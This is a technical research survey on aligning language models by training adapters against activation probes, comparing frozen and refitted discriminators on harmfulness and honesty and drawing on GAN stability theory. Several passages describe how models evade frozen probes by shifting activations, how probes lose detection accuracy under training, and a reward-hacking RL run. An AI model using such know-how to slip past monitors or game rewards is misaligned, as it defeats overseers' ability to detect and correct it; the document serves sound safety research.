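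That information can be kept only if the mean activations for men and women differ among tweets with the same sentiment and these differences cancel overall. Anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can then read gender from the activations. He and colleagues prove that this holds for any association between a binary task and a binary attribute. The result applies to adapters as well as to *LEACE* because it depends only on the means of the final activations.

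An audit also has to separate what the activations reveal from what the task label reveals by itself. In the tweet example, the sentiment label alone reveals a lot about gender. Wang and colleagues found that in a real collection of photographs, the correct object labels were enough to predict the gender of the people pictured 67.7% of the time. Erasing gender from a model's activations cannot remove the information about gender in its correct answers.

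He and colleagues therefore propose equalising the means within each task class instead of overall. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. After ordinary *LEACE*, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure could still have looked successful, because a probe that saw only the activations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. The modified method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under *LEACE*, and kept leakage among patients with the same diagnosis within a preset margin of the *LEACE* level. It needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and it leaves the association between them in place.

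## Fixed and refitted discriminators compared

Refitting the discriminator takes far more steps than training the adapter, so it should improve the results enough to justify them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests whether it does by training the same language models against the same kinds of discriminator under three regimes. A frozen discriminator keeps its initial weights throughout. An updated discriminator is refitted from its current weights after each adapter step, and a retrained one is refitted from scratch.

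An earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, covered only harmfulness but reported the same main result. Models trained against frozen probes stayed largely harmful, and both kinds of refitting substantially reduced harmful compliance. The full study also covers honesty, adds comparisons with other methods, and gives a less favorable account of what the models write in place of harmful answers.

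### One adapter step

The harmfulness runs started from Mistral 7B Instruct and from a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. Both models helped with most harmful requests, so there was plenty of behaviour to change. The researchers put rank-64 LoRA adapters on every layer and fitted the first discriminator for 5,000 steps if it was linear, or 3,000 if it was a polytope. Each adapter step then went as follows:

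1. The current model wrote completions of up to 256 tokens for 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts.
2. The discriminator scored every completion token at layer 19, and the hinge loss penalised any score above −1.
3. The KL anchor compared the adapted and original models on 16 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, drawn from a fixed pool of 1,000. A coefficient β set its weight, with β = 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.
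4. The optimiser updated the adapter to lower the combined loss.
5. Except in the frozen regime, the researchers ran the labelled completions through the changed model and refitted the discriminator on the new activations.

Each update took 2,000 steps for a linear discriminator and 500 for a polytope. A harmfulness run had only 50 adapter steps, with one update per adapter step, so the linear discriminator trained for 100,000 update steps in total. Retraining repeated the full initial schedule each time, for a total of 250,000 steps over the same run.

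The honesty runs lasted 30 adapter steps and used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. The discriminators read layers 20 to 35. The model had up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. The KL anchor used answers written by the original Qwen3-14B, with β = 16.

### Why a frozen discriminator fails

When the discriminators were frozen, their part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful help. StrongREJECT uses a judge model to score the harmfulness of each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (full, usable help with the harmful request). On 100 prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of frozen discriminator.

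For example, suppose a linear discriminator gives harmful completions a mean score of +2 and benign ones a mean of −2, with its boundary at 0. If every completion scored exactly its class mean, the hinge loss max(0, 1 + z), where z is the score, would be 3 for harmful completions and 0 for benign ones, an average of 1.5 across the two classes.

If the adapter shifts every activation so that all scores fall by 4, the harmful mean moves to −2 and the benign mean to −6. Both are past the margin, so the loss is 0 and the old boundary flags nothing. But the means are still 4 apart, and the later layers can still use the difference between the classes. A discriminator fitted to the new activations would put its boundary at −4, halfway between the means. The mean scores would again be +2 and −2, and the loss would return to 1.5.

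More realistically, the scores in each class might follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The original boundary then flags 97.7% of harmful completions before the shift and 2.3% after it. The AUROC is 0.998 both times, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

Ordinary model updates can have a similar effect on a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated release and kept the probe. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Here the scores rose instead of falling, and Shire and Kim could account for the new rates only by including both the shift in the scores'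 mean and the change in their spread.

The measurements in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fit the example well. Under a frozen linear discriminator, the mean scores of harmful and benign completions fell together until the harmful mean crossed the boundary. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five adapter steps shows the two classes, still separate, shifting together in the direction opposite to the discriminator's weight vector until no harmful points remain on the flagged side. The researchers conclude that the model evaded the frozen discriminator by translating its activations, without restructuring the concept.

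Later results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reran the harmfulness experiment with the same data and anchor. On 1,000 held-out answers, the AUROC of the probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the discriminator used in training was fixed or refitted.

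A pure translation could not have produced these AUROCs. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.87 would mean the class means were about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and 0.58 to 0.64 would mean 0.3 to 0.5. So most of the separation along the original direction was lost. A newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the separation had moved to other directions. The example above describes the main failure correctly, but the frozen runs seem to have involved some rotation too.

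Ordinary drift is another possible explanation, because probes can become less accurate even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Drift doesn't explain the harmfulness result, though, because the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.87 on a control that Fel and colleagues trained without any penalty for harm.

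### What refitting changes

Refitting cancels the benefit of a uniform shift, so the adapter can keep the loss down only through changes that refitting doesn't undo. It could bring the two classes closer together, which would make the concept harder to read. Or it could make the model's own completions resemble benign text, because the refit uses fixed, labelled text rather than those completions.

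In the updated and retrained regimes, the discriminator's direction w rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also about 90 degrees apart, so by then w had little in common with the original direction. Some of this rotation may have occurred only because fitted directions are unstable. Fel and colleagues instead measured the difference between class means, which rotated by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 in Llama.

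Rotation may also help explain why refitted discriminators affect behaviour so strongly. A frozen linear discriminator always pushes representations in one direction, while a rotating one pushes them in new directions during training, so the changes can build up until later layers no longer process harmful requests normally. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to train against a discriminator whose direction changes at the same rate but at random.

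Updating the discriminator and retraining it from scratch had similar effects overall. The researchers infer that refitting to the changed activations matters more than whether each refit starts from the old weights. Updating is more practical because it needs less than half as many steps for a linear discriminator and a sixth as many for a polytope.

### Harmfulness and general ability

For each run, the researchers selected the adapter step with the lowest harmfulness on JailbreakBench among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. They then tested the selected models on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores for plain requests, where lower is better. The last two rows are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the likelihood of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

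| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-linear polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Non-linear polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Non-linear polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.59 |

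Refitting the discriminator made a very large difference in all four comparisons with a frozen one, far more than noise could plausibly produce. The original Llama 3 8B, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09, so the best adapters brought the altered copy back to about that level or below it.

The smaller differences in the table are much less certain. When the researchers scored the selected models again on 40 ClearHarm prompts, the updated linear run on Llama scored 0.35 instead of 0.22, and the updated polytope scored 0.13 instead of 0.05. A gap of 0.1 between two methods is therefore little evidence that they really differ.

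Whether a non-linear polytope gave a better training signal than a single linear discriminator depended on the model and on whether the researchers updated or retrained the polytope. The updated polytope did better on both models, while the retrained one did better on Mistral but worse on Llama. The researchers also varied the number of facets K from 1 to 64 on Mistral, and the trade-offs between harmfulness and ability overlapped. K = 64 was slightly better than the rest, and the single linear discriminator performed comparably. Someone repeating the work could reasonably start with the linear version.

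General ability was the average score on three tests: 285 academic questions from MMLU, 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Both models kept about 96% of their original average with the updated linear discriminator. With the updated polytope, Mistral kept 96% and Llama kept 100%. Because the selection rule already required at least 95%, the main finding is that harmfulness could be reduced so far while meeting that requirement.

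Instruction following fell in all eight refitted runs, by 1 to 9 percentage points. On Llama, this is probably because the baseline score was unusually high, since every other version of the model also scored lower, including the one with its refusals intact. On Mistral, the frozen runs held steady or improved slightly while the refitted runs lost 1 to 6 points, so refitting may slightly impair instruction following. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so a larger test would be needed to be sure.

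The fairest comparison with DPO used Mistral and gave every method the same pairs of harmful and benign answers to the same prompts. Training against discriminators gave a better balance of harmlessness and ability with fewer than 5,000 pairs, and DPO did equally well only at 5,000. DPO also needs both kinds of answer to each prompt, whereas a discriminator can learn from unrelated examples. DPO's advantage is that it trains on examples of what the model should write instead of a harmful answer.

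Of the two steering methods that the adapters outperformed, SafeFlow is the more informative comparison because it used the same kind of fitted polytope, with 16 facets. Whenever an activation lay outside the safe region during generation, SafeFlow ran 100 small optimisation steps to move it back inside. A discriminator of the same form was therefore more useful for training an adapter than for correcting activations during generation. This fits the idea that refitting the discriminator as the model changes is important, but the two approaches differ in too many other ways to identify the reason.

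Fel and colleagues reran the method and confirmed that it works outside the original group, though with somewhat weaker results. Training through an updated linear discriminator lowered the ClearHarm score from 0.73 to 0.21 on Mistral and from 0.72 to 0.30 on Llama. They tried many strengths for the discriminator's loss, but none brought the JailbreakBench score below 0.15 while the model kept 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. They ran each setting only once, so the exact limit is uncertain.

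### What the models write instead

StrongREJECT gives a low score to any reply that offers no usable help, whether it is a polite refusal or gibberish. To tell the two apart, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sorted the models' replies into eight categories. Simple rules picked out repetitive or degenerate text, and a language model classified the rest.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the selected updated models. Many replies were soft refusals, which answer a safer question without saying so. For example, a request about evading taxes drew advice on reducing a tax bill legally. Others looked compliant but were empty, such as a program made of placeholder comments and functions that don't exist. Some changed the subject, as when a request about counterfeit money produced a reflection on rivers and paintings. A large share, particularly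 from Mistral, was broken text. Asked for a strategy for posting fake product reviews, one adapted model introduced a strategy and then counted from 1 to 61.

The earlier version called these results natural refusals, and its abstract describes only benign reinterpretations and enthusiastic changes of subject. The fuller classification makes that name hard to defend. A model that breaks down when asked for something harmful is safer than one that helps, but it hasn't learned to decline. A user who asks a borderline question for a good reason would get no explanation and might not realise the answer is evasive.

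This outcome is unsurprising, because the training includes no examples of good replies to harmful requests. An obvious remedy is to add a modest number of written refusals to the training data, alongside the discriminator's signal. The study doesn't test this.

Broken or evasive answers would be more worrying if they spread to harmless requests. The researchers tested this with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which sound alarming but are innocent. Full and partial refusals together stayed at or below 6%, compared with 1 to 2% for the starting models. This is encouraging, but the test is poorly suited to detecting broken or evasive answers, because it sorts responses into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and these models hardly ever refuse openly even when the request is harmful. Counting reinterpreted or garbled answers to safe prompts would be more useful. In the rerun, which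 reports how many safe prompts the models answered, Mistral stayed at 98% while Llama fell from 98% to 90%.

The adapted models gave less harmful help than the DPO models in most of the study's attack tests, but the researchers caution that these attacks were not tailored to the method and can't establish that a model is secure. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless conversations alone, restored harmful behavior in all four adapted Llama models tested.

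### Honesty

The side effects were much milder when the target was dishonesty. On 100 items from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its stated belief 47% of the time before training. After training, the rate was 63% with an updated linear discriminator, 70% with a non-linear polytope and 75% with a linear polytope, without much loss of general ability in any case.

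The improvement over the starting model is convincing, but the ranking of the three discriminators isn't, because each percentage is based on 100 items and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The researchers also chose the adapter step with the highest MASK score and reported that same score. Taking the best of up to 30 noisy measurements probably inflated all three figures a little. Testing the chosen steps on fresh items would remove that bias.

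The gains were uneven across the benchmark's six categories. On items about statistics, the linear discriminator left honesty at 60% while the non-linear polytope raised it to 90%. On items that asked for disinformation, the linear discriminator raised honesty from 17% to 50%, while the polytope raised it only to 33%. Each category contains so few items that two or three answers could account for much of these differences.

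The adapted models' answers stayed coherent and on topic. When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen3-14B invented whistleblowers and a suppressed memo, although it had said the animal was real when asked plainly. The model trained against the polytope replied that fossils prove the animal existed and set out the evidence. When asked for a post listing proofs that the Earth is flat, the model trained against the linear discriminator rebutted the usual claims.

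Dishonesty training avoided the breakdowns seen with harmfulness, but the reason is unclear because the models, layers and anchors all differed. One likely reason is that Qwen3-14B already states its beliefs correctly when it isn't pressured, so training only has to make that behaviour more common. The two starting models in the harmfulness runs rarely refused anything, so training had no well-established refusal behaviour to build on. The honesty results also come only from updated discriminators, so the evidence against frozen ones comes only from the harmfulness runs.

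### Whether a fresh probe can still read the concept

Training against a refitted discriminator did not erase the concept. Linear probes fitted from scratch on the selected updated models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 of the starting models. Dishonesty was still almost perfectly readable, at 0.98 to 0.99. Linear probes could read the concept even after training against a non-linear polytope.

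These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they could hide a loss at the layer used in training. A layer-by-layer plot mostly rules this out for harmfulness. AUROC stayed high at almost every layer, and only the retrained regime made harmfulness harder to read from some later layers.

The researchers repeated the test on data from other sources, with 100 unused examples per class. On harmful and benign prompts from an independent collection, the probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 for Mistral and 0.93 to 0.94 for Llama, within 0.02 of the scores for the starting models. The largest drop in any test was 0.06, for Mistral trained with the polytope discriminator, on completions of the prompts used in adapter training. On MASK, the score for dishonesty was already low at 0.73, and it fell to 0.72 after training with the linear discriminator and 0.69 with the polytope.

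A fresh probe's AUROC measures whether the concept can still be detected by fitting a new probe, and gives almost no indication of whether the training worked. For Mistral with a linear discriminator, the run with a frozen discriminator scored 0.88 and the run with an updated one scored 0.87, although the first model was still harmful and the second mostly wasn't.

A toy network built by Fel and colleagues gives some theoretical reason to expect problems from very frequent refitting. When they repeatedly removed a concept's current linear direction, the concept eventually took a form that only a non-linear probe could read. They found little sign of this in the language models. Even after much longer training than the original 50 steps, a small non-linear probe improved on a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty.

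### When a fixed discriminator is enough

The frozen discriminator failed in a setup where the adapter's gradient passed directly through the activations being scored. Fel and colleagues instead had the adapted model write text, passed that text through a frozen copy of the original model, and scored the copy's activations along a fixed direction, the difference between the harmful and benign means. Training used this score as a reward, making low-scoring text more likely and high-scoring text less likely.

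An adapter can't improve its score here just by shifting its own activations; it has to change the text, because the score comes from a different network. On JailbreakBench, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 for both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 when the gradient passed through an updated discriminator. Refitting the direction on the model under training brought no clear further improvement. On ClearHarm, Mistral scored 0.01 with and without refitting, while Llama scored 0.02 with it and 0.03 without.

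Training against the frozen discriminator also increased refusals. Mistral answered 80% of the safe prompts and Llama 86%, down from 98% for both before training. With longer training, the models wrote long moralising passages or repeated the same refusal over and over, and the frozen discriminator still scored this text as harmless. Freezing the discriminator therefore prevents one kind of evasion, but the text can still be over-optimised.

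A discriminator can also lose accuracy while the training succeeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a probe's output reduced the reward for exploiting flaws in the task. The exploits disappeared, but the same probe's detection rate on known exploits fell from 89% to 48% by the end of the run. The probe's output alone could not have distinguished this run from one in which the exploits continued undetected.

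## Keeping the two-player training stable

Gradient descent on a single fixed loss usually settles, because each sufficiently small step lowers the loss. Training an adapter against a refitted discriminator may not settle, because each adapter step changes the discriminator's loss and each refit changes the adapter's. The two can cycle indefinitely even if every update lowers the loss it is meant to lower.

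### A game that never settles

In the simplest example, each player controls one number. The adapter chooses θ to minimise the product θψ, and the discriminator chooses ψ to maximise it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses this game as a miniature GAN. In terms of activations, the wanted ones are at 0, the unwanted ones are at θ, and the discriminator is a linear probe with slope ψ. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the two groups coincide and the probe is flat.

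If both players move at the same time with step size h, the updates are

θ ← θ − hψ and ψ ← ψ + hθ

The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes from θ² + ψ² to (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The distance grows at any nonzero step size, though more slowly when h is smaller.

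When the players alternate, the discriminator responds to the adapter's new position instead of its old one. These updates leave θ² − hθψ + ψ² unchanged, so (θ, ψ) moves around a fixed ellipse. At h = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle and a lap takes about 63 steps. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the adapter reaches 0 after about 16 steps, but by then the discriminator's slope is close to its maximum and pushes the adapter past 0.

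Extra discriminator steps don't help here, because for any θ other than 0 a steeper probe is always better for the discriminator, so it has no best slope to reach. Mescheder and colleagues derived a limit on these steps, which at h = 0.1 is 400 per adapter step. Beyond it, the motion grows instead of circling. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that averaging the weights over time narrows the orbit but doesn't make it converge. Adding a loss that pulls the generator's outputs towards those of its own averaged copy did.

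### Penalising the discriminator's slope

Nothing in the game returns the probe to ψ = 0 once the groups coincide. A gradient penalty does this by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, which changes its update to

ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ)

With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, even simultaneous steps now spiral inwards, and after 100 steps the distance is below 1% of its starting value. Simultaneous steps converge here only if the penalty strength γ is greater than h.

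The penalty also makes it useful to refit the discriminator fully before every adapter step. The best slope for a given θ is now θ/γ, so with full refitting the adapter's update becomes θ ← (1 − h/γ)θ. With the same settings, the distance falls by 10% per step without circling.

For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the average squared length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. The penalty is called R₁ when the average is over real samples and R₂ when it is over generated ones. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rates are small.

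For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere, so both penalties reduce to (γ/2)‖w‖², the ordinary weight penalty that Gao and colleagues tuned in *RAPTOR*. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used weight decay, which is similar, but set it so low that it shrinks the weights by at most 0.02% over a 2,000-step refit. Its hinge loss probably did more to limit the size of w.

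Like Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem, this one assumes that the real data stay fixed, so it applies only loosely to adapter training. The September 2026 study's adapter loss also pushes both groups' scores below −1, while refitting the discriminator keeps moving the boundary back between the groups, so the training may have no equilibrium.

Theorists are still working on the problem. *Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) adds a damping term that opposes the players' velocity. In the paper's experiment on the miniature GAN, ordinary training circled the equilibrium, while damped training spiralled in to it. The paper's theorem bounds only the velocity, so by itself it shows that training comes to rest, but not that it does so at the equilibrium.

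### Relativistic losses

An ordinary discriminator scores each sample by itself. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) proposed scoring differences instead. If C(a) is the score of a real sample and C(b) that of a generated one, with higher scores for samples that look real, the discriminator minimises

log(1 + e^(−(C(a) − C(b))))

and the generator minimises the same expression with a and b exchanged. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain the advantage. With a single boundary, a generator can satisfy the discriminator by moving all its samples just past it, which leaves out much of the variety in the data. Comparing generated samples with individual real ones in effect puts a boundary near each real sample.

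Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss can fail to converge without a penalty, and that adding R₁ or R₂ restores convergence near the equilibrium. They trained small image networks on StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With both penalties, the relativistic loss reproduced all 1,000 kinds and the classic loss only 693. With R₁ alone, training diverged under both losses at every penalty strength they tried, from 0.1 to 100, as the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. For a non-linear discriminator on activations, this suggests penalising the discriminator's gradient on both groups of activations.

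Exact gradient penalties require differentiating twice, which takes a lot of compute. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) instead adds a little noise to the input and penalises the squared change in the score. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses a similar approximation and also penalises scores far from zero, because a relativistic loss doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount.

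That blind spot could be useful for adapters, because a uniform shift of the activations changes every score from a linear probe equally and so would not lower a relativistic loss, even if the probe were frozen. But the loss falls as the difference between the groups shrinks or reverses, so it suits matching two groups better than moving both to the same side of a boundary. Its value for installing or reducing a concept is untested.

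### GANPO: matching a reference model

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies relativistic losses to language model activations. Its method, GANPO, supplements preference training methods such as DPO with discriminators that keep the activations of the model being trained (the policy) close to those of a frozen reference model.

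DPO already limits how far the policy departs from the reference, but it compares token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues point out that "Hi there" is close in meaning to "Good morning to you" even though the tokens are far apart. "Hit there" is much closer to "Hi there" as tokens, but means something different. They expect distances between activations to follow meaning more closely.

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Both models process both answers, which gives four sets of final-layer activations:

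- R⁺, from the reference on the preferred answer
- R⁻, from the reference on the rejected answer
- P⁺, from the policy on the preferred answer
- P⁻, from the policy on the rejected answer

One discriminator learns to score R⁺ above P⁺ and P⁺ above R⁻. The other learns to score R⁻ above P⁻ and P⁻ above R⁺. The policy minimises the DPO loss plus an adversarial loss, which falls when the first discriminator scores P⁺ higher or the second scores P⁻ higher.

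The loss is a relativistic one that uses averages instead of pairs. For an activation h from the policy, the estimated probability that it came from the reference is

1/(1 + e^(−(C(h) − m)))

where m is the average score of the reference's activations. If C(h) = 1 and m = 4, the probability is 0.047. The policy minimises log(1 − probability), and the size of that loss's gradient with respect to C(h) is also 0.047. This is the reversed loss again, with its weakest push on the activations that are easiest to tell apart. It may do little harm here because preference training normally starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so the discriminators have nothing to detect at first.

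Each discriminator is a small transformer that reads the activations of a whole response and produces one score. It gets one update per policy update, at half the policy's learning rate. Its input and output layers use spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value to limit how much a change in the layer's input can change its output.

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares their answers with a baseline model's. The table shows win rates in percent, first raw and then corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

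| Training | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.76 / 27.79 | 33.90 / 32.34 |
| DPO with GANPO | 24.17 / 29.69 | 35.23 / 33.87 |
| SimPO | 30.66 / 36.03 | 44.09 / 48.31 |
| SimPO with GANPO | 31.37 / 36.74 | 46.11 / 50.48 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. GANPO improved all eight figures, by 0.7 to 2.2 points, with almost no change in answer length. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone could produce a single gain of this size, but the consistency of the gains is more persuasive. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy differed from DPO's by less than half a point.

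The form of the discriminator seems to have mattered. On Gemma, only the transformer discriminator improved on plain DPO. A small feed-forward discriminator gave a length-corrected win rate of 27.52% and a fixed distance measure gave 27.03%, both slightly below plain DPO. The September 2026 study, however, got large effects from a single linear probe, perhaps because harmfulness is easier to detect from single tokens than subtle differences between two versions of a model.

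GANPO's clearest benefit appeared when the models sampled words more randomly. As the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, the DPO model's accuracy at following strict formatting instructions fell by nearly 20%, and the GANPO model's fell less. Jiang and colleagues also compared the discriminator's scores with those of a strong judge model on text sampled at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.52, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. Much text at these temperatures is incoherent, so the discriminator may have been detecting broken text rather than judging quality.

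Adding GANPO lengthened DPO training by 4–5% and SimPO training by 34–50%. The larger increase for SimPO is expected, because SimPO on its own has no reference model to run.

Matching a reference is easier than installing a concept. In GANPO, the discriminator mainly distinguishes which model produced an activation for the same text. The reference never changes, and the policy's activations start out matching it, which is closer to the assumptions of the convergence theorems. When installing a concept, the two groups of activations start apart and both can move, and training has to change what the model does. A discriminator at chance means that a GANPO policy has stayed close to its reference, but it doesn't show whether a concept is present.

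GANPO therefore anchors the policy to the reference model more than it edits concepts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may inherit defects in the reference's representations. They considered using a stronger model as the reference, but argued that its activations would differ so much from the policy's that the discriminators would learn superficial differences and stop giving a useful gradient. They did not test this.

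### How activations go wrong

A discriminator can become too strong to give a useful gradient. The signs are a discriminator loss near zero and a gradient at the activations that either vanishes or grows large and erratic. A linear probe with a hinge loss avoids the vanishing gradient, and a slope penalty is the standard remedy for a non-linear discriminator. Another option is to add random noise to the activations before the discriminator scores them. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this kind of noise makes the miniature GAN converge under the usual logarithmic loss. The evidence for both the penalty and the noise comes from GANs, not adapters.

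A weak discriminator and a stale one can look alike, because both let the adapter's loss fall without the intended change. Comparing the discriminator's loss on held-out activations before and after each refit distinguishes them. If refitting lowers the loss sharply, the discriminator was stale and needs more frequent or longer refits. If the loss stays high but a larger classifier can separate the groups, the discriminator is too weak.

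The whole cloud of activations can also drift. An early sign is that the average scores of both classes, measured with a saved copy of the first discriminator, move together. Refitting the discriminator removes the adapter's incentive for a uniform shift, but the activations may still move away from anything the later layers normally receive. The Fréchet distance measures this on ordinary text:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

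where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations before and after training. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used this distance to compare artificial activations with real ones. Two sets of real activations gave 0.22 in a Llama model with one billion weights and 2.60 in one with eight billion, so each model needs its own baseline. Using the distance to monitor adapter training is a reasonable idea that nobody has tested.

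A related problem is that activations can grow longer. If a linear probe with b = 0 gives an activation a score of −0.5, doubling the activation's length changes the score to −1, which satisfies the hinge loss without any change in direction. This growth can be detected by comparing the activations' root-mean-square length with that of the original model. One remedy is to scale every activation to the same length before scoring it, so that length doesn't affect the score. This would also hide any real information in the length, and its effect on adapter training hasn't been measured.

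A reader can easily spot when a model collapses into repetitive text, but the discriminator's score doesn't always show it. The September 2026 study flagged text that compressed unusually well, repeated short phrases, had few distinct tokens or included long strings of numbers. Steering can cause the same collapse. In one example from Luo, Feng and colleagues, a model steered towards scientific testing kept repeating "the determination of the method". They trained a generative model on a billion activations and used it to move steered activations back towards normal ones, which made the text more fluent for the same strength of steering. Nobody has tried this during adapter training, where adding examples of good replies would be simpler.

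### Setting the controls

The two most detailed recipes for language models differ enormously:

| Control | September 2026 study | GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator steps per model step | 2,000 for a linear probe, 500 for a polytope | 1 |
| Model's learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ |
| Discriminator's learning rate | 10⁻³ | half the model's |

Both may have worked because their aims differed. GANPO's discriminators only have to track a policy that moves slowly away from its reference, while the September 2026 study's adapter changed the model's behaviour within 50 steps.

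Refitting helps, but nobody has tested how few discriminator steps are enough for a linear probe. A sensible approach is to refit until the held-out loss stops falling. The best ratio of learning rates is also unknown. Mescheder and colleagues found that giving the players different rates didn't help in their miniature GAN. Huang and colleagues note that high learning rates or momentum often made a standard image GAN fail, but nobody has tested whether momentum harms adapter training.

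The September 2026 study used rank 64 throughout, so it provides no evidence about the effect of rank. A lower rank would restrict the adapter's changes to fewer directions, but it wouldn't prevent drift, because even a rank-one adapter has the one output direction needed to shift all activations along −w.

The KL anchor is the main brake on the adapter. For each answer token in a set of ordinary exchanges, it adds

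β · Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and adapted models give to each possible next token v. The penalty is highest where the adapted model has nearly ruled out tokens that the original considered likely. An average divergence of 0.05 adds 0.8 to the loss at Mistral's β of 16 and 0.2 at Llama's β of 4. The anchor has no gradient at the start, when p and q are equal, and pushes back harder as they separate.

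In the θψ game, a comparable anchor is (β/2)(θ − θ₀)², where θ₀ is the adapter's starting point. It damps the motion just as the gradient penalty does, and θ still reaches 0. But the probe ends with a slope of βθ₀ instead of 0, because its push on the adapter must balance the anchor's pull toward θ₀. If the same happens in a real network, stopping the discriminator's updates and continuing to train with the anchor alone would undo part of the change.

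A real KL anchor penalizes only changes in the model's outputs on the prompts it covers. In the harmfulness runs those prompts were benign instructions, so the anchor did not penalize the adapter for broken replies to harmful requests. This may be why Mistral produced so much disrupted text despite the larger β. The rerun by Fel and colleagues comes closest to testing the anchor's weight, but it varied the weight of the discriminator's loss instead.

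The loop may never settle, so the method has to include a rule for when to stop. The September 2026 study kept the best-behaved version that retained at least 95% of the original ability. In the honesty runs, this rule selected step 17 of 30 for the linear probe and step 18 of 30 for the non-linear polytope. Discriminator loss would be a poor basis for the choice, because it was misleading in the frozen runs and, with refitting, can stay level while behaviour improves.

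The 95% threshold is not very precise. Mistral averaged 47% on the three ability tests, so a 5% loss is about 2.3 points, which is roughly one standard error for tests of this size. Comparing both models on the same questions cancels some of that noise, but larger tests would make the rule more reliable. Requiring a minimum share of coherent replies would also stop the rule from selecting a version of the model that is harmless only because its replies are incoherent.

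## Testing whether the new representation behaves as intended

When training stops, the discriminator's score usually looks right, but the runs with frozen discriminators showed that this is weak evidence that the representation behaves as intended. Stronger tests use other classifiers and data, then the model's answers, and finally interventions on its activations.

### The tests in order of strength

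The table describes seven tests for an adapter meant to make a model less dishonest.

| Test | A pass means | A fail means |
|---|---|---|
| Training discriminator's score | The adapter lowered its own loss | Training didn't work, perhaps because the anchor was too strong |
| Held-out probes, fitted on the original model but never used in training | The change isn't specific to one discriminator | The adapter may have satisfied only that discriminator |
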